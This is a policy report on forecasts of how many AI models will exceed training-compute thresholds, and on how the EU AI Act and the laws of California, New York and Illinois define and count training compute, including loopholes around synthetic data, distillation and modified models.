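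Concentrating training compute in the largest run brings the first crossing forward but tends to lower the number of crossings later, when total compute is greater. Suppose developers use 5 × 10^26 FLOP for training in one year. If the largest run uses a tenth of that, it reaches only 5 × 10^25, and no model crosses 10^26. If it uses half, at least one model does. Now suppose the total is 10^28 FLOP. If the largest run uses half, the rest is enough for at most 50 other runs of 10^26. If it uses a tenth, the rest is enough for 90.

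The growth rate of the total also matters, because errors in it compound. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But according to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will eventually slow to match. Over four years, growth of 3.3-fold rather than 2.5-fold a year would make the total three times as large. Both figures include chips that run finished models, so they are only a rough guide to training.

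Kumar and Manning allow for this kind of uncertainty by giving 90 percent intervals. For the end of 2028, they forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26, the threshold in California's bill and in the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule of January 2025. In their forecast, raising the threshold tenfold cuts the median count only by about half, because the largest runs by 2028 are far above both thresholds.

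### Working down from the largest run

Epoch AI started from the largest run instead and worked out its size from the money spent on chips, the performance that money buys and the length of the run. The calculation is easy to follow for early 2025. The largest cluster then cost about $3 billion. Epoch AI put the price of an Nvidia H100 at $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of the servers and cables, so at $36,000 the money buys about 83,000 chips. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If the chips average 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, the total is

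83,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, which xAI trained on a cluster of roughly this cost.

Epoch AI then took every notable model from 2010 to 2024 with a known or estimated compute figure and expressed that figure as a fraction of the largest training run at the time. A model counted as notable if it advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or users, cost a lot to train, or mattered historically. A few models used nearly as much compute as the largest, but many used far less. Epoch AI projected how many notable models would appear each year, drew that many at random from the distribution of these fractions, and counted those above each threshold.

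It has three scenarios. The median one extends past trends, with the compute of the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year, the number of notable models growing 18 percent a year, and the number with compute close to the largest run's growing 11 percent a year.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
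| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI cut the cost of the largest cluster of 2030 in its median scenario from $300 billion to $200 billion, because training all the models in the first version would have taken more power than it thought the world could supply. The revised scenario needs about 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, around half of what Epoch AI expected all AI data centers to have. The aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI considers plausible but unlikely.

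In 2025, the 10^26 threshold was close to the frontier, so the forecast count depended heavily on how many developers could keep up with the leader. By 2030, the threshold is near the middle of the range of model sizes, and the count depends mainly on the total number of models and how their sizes are distributed. That distribution varies considerably from year to year, and using the 2010 pattern instead of the 2017 one can change the count by up to a factor of two. Spending on the largest cluster matters less than these factors, and chip efficiency and the length of training runs hardly matter.

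Epoch AI also tested the method on past years. Forecasts for 2024 using only data up to 2022 missed the number of new models above a threshold by 5 on average, and forecasts using data up to 2019 missed by 8.5. An error of that size matters much more for a forecast of 10 models than for one of 235. The test was also easier than the real task because it extended past compute growth directly, without predicting spending.

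### Why the count speeds up

In both forecasts, more models cross a fixed threshold each year than the year before. To see why, suppose developers release 35 models in every period. Five use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, ten use between a hundredth and a tenth, and twenty use between a thousandth and a hundredth. The largest run's compute grows tenfold from one period to the next, which takes about 17 months at fivefold growth a year.

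| Period | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^26 | Total above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^27 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10^28 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 10^29 | 35 | 55 | 5 |

On a logarithmic scale, the frontier climbs by the same distance at each step, but the number of new models above the threshold rises by 10 and then by 20, because each step brings a more crowded group of smaller models over the threshold. Measured in plain operations, the frontier still grows faster, increasing tenfold while the number of new models above the threshold increases two- or threefold. This would happen even if the number of developers and models stayed constant. Since that number has been growing, real counts should climb more steeply.

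The last column gives the results for a relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning tested a threshold at a tenth of the largest run to date and found that it would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no upward trend. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a steady number. The drawback is that a new model would not be covered even if it were just as capable as one covered three years earlier. This makes sense only if the earlier models turned out to be safe or society has learned to cope with them.

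### Why the two forecasts differ

The two forecasts' headline numbers are for different years. Epoch AI's median forecast rises from 80 models above 10^26 at the start of 2028 to 235 at the start of 2030, which suggests roughly 140 at the start of 2029. Kumar and Manning's median for almost the same date is 81. Epoch AI's implied figure is about 70 percent higher, though still just inside Kumar and Manning's interval.

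Definitions don't explain the gap, which is probably larger than it appears because two of Epoch AI's counting rules lower its numbers. Epoch AI counted only notable models with an estimate of their training compute, and it warned that this leaves out many models well below the frontier. In May 2025 it knew of at least 324 models likely above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate. It also counted a model and the later versions built on it as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 made a single entry.

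Kumar and Manning expected more models near the frontier than Epoch AI did. They forecast 14 to 16 models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, while Epoch AI's median scenario has about 7 in 2025 and 9 in 2028. Since they still forecast fewer models above 10^26, they most likely expected the largest run's compute to grow more slowly.

The forecasts may differ because Kumar and Manning start from total compute and treat the largest run as a share of it, while Epoch AI let the largest run grow 4.6-fold a year and then checked whether enough compute would be left for everything else. If total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as Emberson found for all AI chips, the share used by a run growing 4.6-fold rises by 40 percent a year. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest run uses about a fifth of all training compute. At that rate it would take up all training compute in under five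 years, unless developers also moved chips from other work into training. Kumar and Manning's approach therefore seems safer for the later years, which makes the slower forecast a little more believable.

### How outsiders estimate undisclosed compute

Checking either forecast requires knowing how much compute developers used. When a company publishes a model's parameter count and the amount of its training data, the 6ND formula is enough to estimate this. In *Estimation*, part of the guide to its database, Epoch AI prefers this method to one based on hardware, because outsiders usually have to guess how close the chips came to their top speed.

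The guess about chip speed often doesn't change which thresholds a run crosses. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a page that republishes Epoch AI's data, gives the example of a lab that discloses training on 30,000 H100s for 45 days. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent of the chips' top speed, which puts this one between 3.5 × 10^25 and 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold and below California's. That range assumes the lab trained with 16-bit numbers. If it had trained entirely in 8 bits, where the chip is twice as fast, the upper estimate would be about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and it would be unclear whether the run crossed California's threshold.

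Sometimes the only evidence of a model's training compute is what it cost to train. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI infers compute between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26. Inflection-2.5's developer reported using 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4 and is under the threshold. Epoch AI still listed the model at 10^25 because it outperformed Inflection-2, whose developer had reported using that much compute.

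When there is no such clue, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that matches the score of the model in question. The estimate is the median across all the tests. It is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5. The method also goes out of date quickly. As training methods improve, new models need less compute to reach a given score, so curves fitted to older models overestimate their compute. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which raise their scores by doing extra computation while answering.

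Video generators lack common tests, so Epoch AI relied on viewers' preferences. Meta reported using slightly under 10^25 FLOP to train its Movie Gen model. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 produced better video, and both companies had plenty of chips, so Epoch AI concluded that both models were probably above the threshold. This is a reasonable guess, but better video could also come from better methods.

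Epoch AI labels every entry in its database by confidence. A "confident" figure should be right within a factor of 3, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31, each with 90 percent probability. Epoch's guide uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, based on secondhand reports of the model's hardware and training time. Taken literally, the label gives GPT-4's training compute a range of 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes both the European and American thresholds. Few people would defend either extreme, but there is still no official figure for GPT-4, the model both governments had in mind when they chose their thresholds.

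### The models that crossed

By these estimates, GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25, in March 2023. GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra followed later that year. Developers released another 17 in 2024 and 12 in the first five months of 2025, bringing Epoch AI's published list to 33. The pace of releases is increasing, which is consistent with both forecasts.

The 33 models come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Regulators deal with companies, so overseeing 165 models from 20 companies is a very different job from overseeing 165 companies. Neither forecast gives the number of developers, which Epoch AI named as a priority for later work. The 12 already include Huawei, ByteDance, Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco, so the group is slightly wider than the "handful" of companies that the European Commission described.

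The total of 33 is uncertain, and a careful outsider in mid-2025 could have defended any total from the low twenties to about 55. Epoch AI has numerical estimates for 25 of the models, and 13 of those estimates are less than three times the 10^25 threshold. A few of the 13 are solid, such as the one for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which can be calculated with the 6ND formula, but the true figures for others could easily be below the threshold. Epoch AI also lists o1 and o3 separately, although it thinks OpenAI probably built them on an existing frontier model. If both were built on GPT-4o, Epoch AI's own rule against counting variants would reduce the total to 31. It also names 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't rule out.

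Far fewer models have crossed 10^26. Grok-3 was the first, in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days later. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10^25, but inferred that figure from test scores, and if it is an underestimate by the average error, the true number is 1.4 × 10^26. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is estimated at 1.5 × 10^26, with a plausible range that starts at 5 × 10^25. Grok 4 followed in July and is still the largest training run known to Epoch AI.

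The same estimates can be used to roughly test the forecasts for the relative threshold. Six models from February to July 2025 had at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run at the time they appeared: the two Grok models, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch AI listed it. Five more models from those months, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, have no compute estimate, so the total is between six and eleven. For half a year, that is closer to Kumar and Manning's forecast of 14 to 16 models a year than to Epoch AI's forecast of 7.

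### Whether the forecasts ran high or low

The public record nearly stops after mid-2025. In late November 2026 Epoch AI's list still had 33 models, the newest dated May 2025. The list stalled because Epoch AI has nothing to base an estimate on, not because it is slow to record releases. It generally adds major models to its main database within two weeks. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half of the notable models have no compute figure, and that the gap is worst at the frontier, where almost every leading model of the past year lacks even a rough one.

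Epoch AI forecast that about 10 models would cross 10^26 by the start of 2026. Outsiders can identify three (Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4), but that is a minimum. The leading developers released more than seven models in the second half of 2025, and any of them might have crossed, although several probably shared a base model and would count as one. If only three crossed, the forecast was too high by about seven, which is somewhat worse than the average miss in Epoch AI's own two-year test.

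The largest known training run, Grok 4, also suggests that the forecast was too high. If frontier compute had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, ten times Grok 4's compute. In November, David Sacks attributed 10^27 FLOP to leading models, but even that is only a fifth of the projected figure.

Spending on compute grew rapidly, so a lack of money doesn't explain the shortfall. Epoch AI had assumed that spending on the largest cluster would roughly triple each year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch's Josh You, finds that OpenAI's total compute spending has grown threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The companies seem to have used more of that compute for experiments and serving customers, and less for a single enormous training run. If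 they return to bigger runs, the count could quickly catch up with the forecast. Even if the largest runs stop growing, the count can keep rising, because a company needs only about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute to cross 10^26.

Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 has held up better so far, though its date is still two years away. Reaching their median of 165 models by the end of 2028, from 33 in May 2025, would take about 37 new models a year. Developers were already adding 29 a year in early 2025. At that rate, the total would still reach about 136, within the forecast's interval of 103 to 306. It would end up below 103 only if the pace fell by a third and stayed there, which seems unlikely given the growth in spending. If anything, the forecast looks low, because the count of 33 includes only models that were public and prominent enough for someone to estimate their compute.

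Nobody outside the companies and a few regulators can say how many models crossed either threshold in 2026, so Epoch AI's forecast of 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 will be hard to check. The companies could quickly settle the question by publishing their training compute, which Ritchie notes they already calculate for regulatory reporting. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argues that the law should require them to publish it.

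## The rules for counting training compute

Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, the long first run on general data, and another 2.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. It also uses 1.5 × 10^25 to generate some of the training text with an older model. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, just above the American threshold of 10^26. If either of the two smaller amounts doesn't count, the model is below the threshold.

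Questions like this hardly mattered when lawmakers chose their thresholds. Pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy writers from Google DeepMind. By early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek was using about 20 percent of the training compute for its reasoning model R1 on stages after pre-training, according to an estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research service. That share is easily large enough to determine whether a model near a threshold crosses it.

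### What the American laws count

Executive Order 14110 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" but didn't say which operations were part of training. Epoch AI interprets the order as counting the compute for pre-training and post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow) together, but not the compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by a model). That is a natural reading, but the order's wording doesn't confirm it.

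California's vetoed SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model would also have been covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The invented model would have met neither test, since its pre-training used fewer than 10^26 operations and its reinforcement learning used fewer than 3 × 10^25.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) replaced the two figures with a single sum, which includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats this clause almost word for word. Illinois also uses a threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according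 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The voluntary federal scheme of 2026 sets no number. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the order that created the scheme left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

The definitions in California and New York don't mention synthetic data or distillation. Both laws count computing "for" the original training run, and a regulator could argue that this includes generating the data for that run. A developer could answer that the legislatures listed what they wanted to add and left out synthetic data. The developer's argument seems a little stronger, but no court has ruled on the question. Neither law defines "material" either, so a developer has some freedom to decide which later changes count.

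### What the European Commission counts

The EU has much more detailed rules, though most are in guidance, not in the Act. Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and Recital 111 gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what this includes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, dated July 18, 2025, explain how the Commission interprets this. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

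As a general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It may leave out:

- tests that don't improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming;
- experiments that helped only because people learned something from them;
- the training of "parent" models used in distillation, and of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning;
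- calculations that the computer repeats only to save memory.

The guidelines also add a lower threshold that isn't in the Act. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Recital 98 had suggested a billion parameters as a sign of generality, and the Commission chose 10^23 as the compute typical for a model of that size trained on a lot of data. Its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smallest models in its sample, which universities and nonprofits had trained purely for research, didn't represent the models the Act should cover.

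Crossing the 10^23 FLOP threshold suggests that a model is general-purpose but does not prove it. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech or only play chess. The count for the 10^23 threshold includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. This is narrower than the count for the 10^25 threshold, so a developer may need two totals for one model.

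Here is how the invented model fares under each approach, with Heim and Koessler's 2024 proposal to count only the original run for comparison:

| Approach | What counts | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | Pre-training | 7.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Executive Order 14110, as Epoch AI understands it | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| California and New York, narrow reading | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
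| California and New York, broad reading | All three | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| European Commission, if the synthetic data is public | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| European Commission, if it is private | All three | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

The European rows are hypothetical, because the model is far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by any count. But a model a tenth of the size would have the same problem, since its total would be above the threshold with private synthetic data (1.1 × 10^25 FLOP) and below it with public data (9.5 × 10^24 FLOP).

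### Synthetic data

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the ten. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, since a developer often can't tell that data apart from other public text.

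The public-data exception is easy to exploit. A developer whose model is slightly above the threshold could publish its synthetic data set and subtract the compute used to generate it, without changing the model. Publishing would give competitors free training data, so a company would do this only if staying below the threshold were worth more to it than keeping the data private.

Generating synthetic data can account for a large share of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 percent as much compute as pre-training, although phi-4 is an extreme case. Developers also use models to filter data, add reasoning steps to math problems and build practice environments for reinforcement learning. The Commission's general rule probably covers much of this work, but its specific instructions deal only with generating data.

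Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate most synthetic data. They argue that a developer can reuse the data to train other models, just as it can reuse human-written text, and that a company that makes its own data shouldn't have a higher count than one that buys the same data. An auditor would also struggle to identify which parts of a data set were generated by a model, and even more to identify which model. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that Recital 111 suggests counting this compute.

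They make an exception for data that depends on the current state of the model being trained. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training steps would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation. Language models that learn by attempting problems also generate their own training material, so a law that counts reinforcement learning needs to count both the attempts and the updates that follow. The American definitions don't specify whether the attempts count.

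### Distillation

Distillation uses compute to train the large "teacher" model, run it to produce outputs, and train the smaller "student" on them, according to Epoch AI. Training the student can take far less compute than training the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

New York's RAISE Act originally treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Mondaq, a legal news site, reported that this applied only if at least $5 million was spent on the distilled model. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause. The Commission's guidelines also leave out the compute used to train the teacher model, though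 compute used to run the teacher to produce private training data appears to count.

This leaves a gap, because a company could train a teacher with 9 × 10^25 operations and then a student with 2 × 10^25 without either model reaching 10^26. The total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the student might be nearly as capable as a single model trained with that amount. A company could also use the gap to hide reinforcement learning. It could apply the reinforcement learning to one copy of the invented model, have that copy write out solutions, and train a fresh copy on them. The fresh copy's count would then leave out the 2.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, which would be counted for the teacher, and add only the operations used to write the solutions and learn from them.

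Counting the teacher's compute in full creates two problems. If a company distilled a dozen small models from one teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, all twelve would count as frontier models, even one that runs on a phone. And a developer that distilled a competitor's model might not know how much compute the competitor had used. New York's spending minimum was a sensible way to limit the first problem, because it would have excluded students that cost little to train without excluding every student. Leaving out the teacher's compute also matters less when the teacher itself is above the threshold. In California, for example, the teacher's developer would already have duties under SB 53, even though the student would not be a frontier model.

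### Discarded runs and merged models

Developers run many experiments that never become part of a finished model. The European Commission excludes these from the training-compute count if their only contribution is what people learned from them. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, similarly excludes discarded versions because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them.

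The distinction is reasonable, but it means the European rules oddly count the compute used to generate discarded text and not the compute used in discarded training runs. The excluded part may also be large, because the big labs had been putting much of their compute into experiments. A developer could try to exclude more by calling an early stage of training an experiment. If it then reused the parameters from that stage, however, it would have to count the compute that produced them, because the Commission includes the compute behind any existing weights that a developer starts from.

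The guidelines apply the same approach to merged models, so a developer that averages the weights of several models or combines them into a larger one must add up the compute for all of them. Erben and colleagues point out that merging brings diminishing returns, so the sum exaggerates what the new model can do. For models that grew from the same base, they would count the base once and then add the separate training of each branch. When a developer starts a mixture-of-experts model from several existing models, they would count only the largest single figure. If ten models took 10^25 FLOP each, the total would be 10^26 under the Commission's approach and 10^25 under theirs. They admit that a developer could hide compute under their rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

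Developers can also leave models separate and send each question to whichever is best at answering it. The Frontier Model Forum would count these as one model only if the developer had trained them together at some point. A company could therefore offer a product built from five models, each trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and stay below the 10^26 threshold. Erben and colleagues don't think this is a serious risk, because a group of models rarely has abilities that none of its members has.

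### Low precision and whole numbers

Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit format roughly doubles a chip's speed, but the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count operations at every precision equally. This seems right, because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost as well in lower precision. A discount for 8-bit operations would let developers train similarly capable models while staying below the threshold.

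The AI Act counts only floating-point operations, a gap that Heim and Koessler saw and the guidelines didn't close. A developer that trained largely with integer arithmetic could therefore argue that most of its operations fall outside Article 51. The Commission could still designate the model, so the gap would mainly cause delay and argument.

More radical designs could make the total depend on how operations are counted. BitNet models store most parameters in about one bit and replace multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that for such a model the multiplier in the 6ND formula might fall from 6 to as little as 0.16, which would cut the invented model's pre-training compute from 7 × 10^25 to about 1.9 × 10^24. However, they derive the 0.16 from energy use. An addition that uses less energy is still one operation, so a regulator that counted operations literally would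 get a much higher total.

### Who answers for a model built on another's

Many companies modify a model that someone else has published. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if its modifications significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modifications used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so hardly anyone who adapts it would qualify. The Commission agrees that few modifications meet the test today and describes the test as "primarily forward-looking".

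A company that passes the test takes on documentation and copyright duties for its own changes. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the new one is too, and the company must notify the Commission.

If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the test uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. For a model the size of Grok 4, the systemic-risk figure is about a fiftieth of what the normal test would allow. A developer that keeps its compute secret may therefore make its model legally riskier for other companies to build on.

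SB 1047 used a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations, about a third of 10^26. The Commission uses a proportion because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model, so whether the same change crossed a fixed threshold would depend on the model's size.

The one-third test also has gaps. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.15 × 10^25, but the second company isn't a provider under the test and the first company's own training is still below 10^25. Three companies in a row could each add just under a third to the compute of the model they received, more than doubling the total without any of them meeting the test. Averaging two downloaded models takes almost no compute, so it wouldn't meet the test either. The Commission calls the test "indicative", so it could still consider how much a model has changed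 if it learned of the change.

California's wording creates a different gap. If one company publishes a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and another adds 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result looks like a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. Read literally, the law may leave a frontier model without a frontier developer. In Europe the second company would clearly be the provider, since it used five-sixths as much compute as the first.

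### Two ways of measuring

Once a developer knows what to count, it can work from the model's structure or from the hardware. The first method uses the 6ND formula or a more detailed version of it. If the invented model has 500 billion active parameters and learns from 23.3 trillion tokens, its pre-training takes

6 × (500 × 10^9) × (23.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

The second method multiplies the number of chips by the training time and the chips' actual speed. With 20,000 chips capable of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed for about 101 days, the result is the same:

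20,000 × (8.75 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 = 7 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware method works for any kind of training, but its result depends heavily on the utilization rate. At 35 percent, the same run comes to 6.1 × 10^25 operations, and at 45 percent, 7.9 × 10^25. The method also can't easily separate computation that counts from computation that doesn't when both run on the same chips. For example, developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, so a raw hardware count could be a third too high.

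The structural method separates the stages of training better but is harder for outsiders to check. The simple formula leaves out the extra compute that long texts require. Including it raises the total for Llama 3.1 405B by about 7 percent, to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They want developers to report both results and regulators to average them, but their main text specifies a geometric mean and their annex a harmonic one. The choice of mean can matter. For example, estimates of 8.5 × 10^25 and 1.19 × 10^26 have a geometric mean just above 10^26 and a harmonic mean just below it.

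The Commission lets providers use either method, or another one, if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions. A provider that reported 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be within the margin even if the true figure were 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. In the smaller version of the invented model, synthetic data makes up about 14 percent of the total, so the permitted error is about twice as large as the item in dispute. The provider must give its best judgment, so it may not simply pick the lowest defensible figure, but an outsider would find it hard to prove that it had.

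Providers must make this estimate before the main training run starts. If it is below 10^25, they must keep monitoring their compute while they develop the model, since later training by the same provider counts toward the same model and could take it over the threshold.

### Proposals for a common standard

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares the lack of a shared standard for compute to doing business without common accounting rules. Companies can't easily compare their figures, and auditors don't know what to check them against.

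The Frontier Model Forum's rules are the closest thing to an industry standard. Besides the points above, they allow approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent. When several versions of one model exceed a threshold, the rules require a report only on the best version in each period, such as six months, and the developer may use its own evaluation to decide which version is best. This saves a lot of repetitive work, but a version with a lower overall score could be more dangerous if it is especially capable in biology.

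Erben and colleagues propose a more general test, so that regulators don't need a new rule for every technique. Computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Developers could skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asked for it. This is harmless for most techniques. For example, Allen AI's Tülu 405B used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP to learn from people's preferences, compared with around 4 × 10^25 for the original training. But even if a law counted synthetic data, the allowance could exclude all of it from the invented model's total, bringing that total back down to 9.5 × 10^25. A developer could also divide its work among several techniques to keep as much of it as possible under the 20 percent limit.

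*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) puts more weight on preventing this kind of gaming. Its seven principles are meant to close loopholes such as distillation, apply consistently across companies and countries, and avoid discouraging developers from reducing risks. The last aim can conflict with the first. Excluding safety training from the count would reward responsible developers, but Erben and colleagues warn that this training often makes a model more capable, so a company could relabel ordinary improvements as safety work. The Commission's narrower exclusion for evaluations and red-teaming avoids most of this problem because tests don't change the model.

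Casper and colleagues also want itemized reports, which may be their most useful suggestion. If the developer of the invented model reported its three amounts separately, a regulator in California or Brussels could apply its own definition. If all developers did this, lawmakers could see how many models would cross the threshold under a different definition. A developer could still misstate an item or put it under the wrong heading, but 1.5 × 10^25 operations would be harder to hide than in a single total.

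## 2025 to 2026: American states join 10^26 to a test of company size

Executive Order 14110 ended in January 2025, but three states have since put its threshold of 10^26 operations into law: California in September 2025, New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. All three added a test of company size, so the heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

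### Why the number survived

Nobody seems to have offered a new technical argument for 10^26 in 2025. State Senator Scott Wiener, whose SB 1047 the governor had vetoed, introduced a lighter bill, SB 53. At a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, he described its threshold as "consistent with what we did with SB 1047 last year". SB 1047 had taken the number from the executive order, so by then the threshold rested mostly on precedent.

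The bill's sponsors also had a practical reason, which appears in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). They wrote that companies training models this large spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on them, so the law would not burden smaller companies. That describes what companies were spending in 2025 better than it describes the cost of reaching the threshold. Heim and Koessler had estimated the compute for 10^26 operations at $70 million, and the price has been falling.

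The 10^26 threshold had also become more useful to a state that wanted its law to apply immediately. It was meant for the next generation of models, but by the time Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 had probably all crossed it.

Crossing the threshold also burdens a developer less under SB 53 than it would have under SB 1047, because SB 53 does not ban releasing dangerous models or require a shutdown capability. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet still opposed the bill, but the Assembly passed it 45 to 7. AI safety bills remained rare. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, counted a dozen in nine states that year, out of 1,102 bills related to AI.

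### The two tiers of SB 53

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue can come from any business, so a frontier lab that earns $50 million counts as large if its parent company sells $10 billion worth of phones.

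| Under SB 53 | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
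| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

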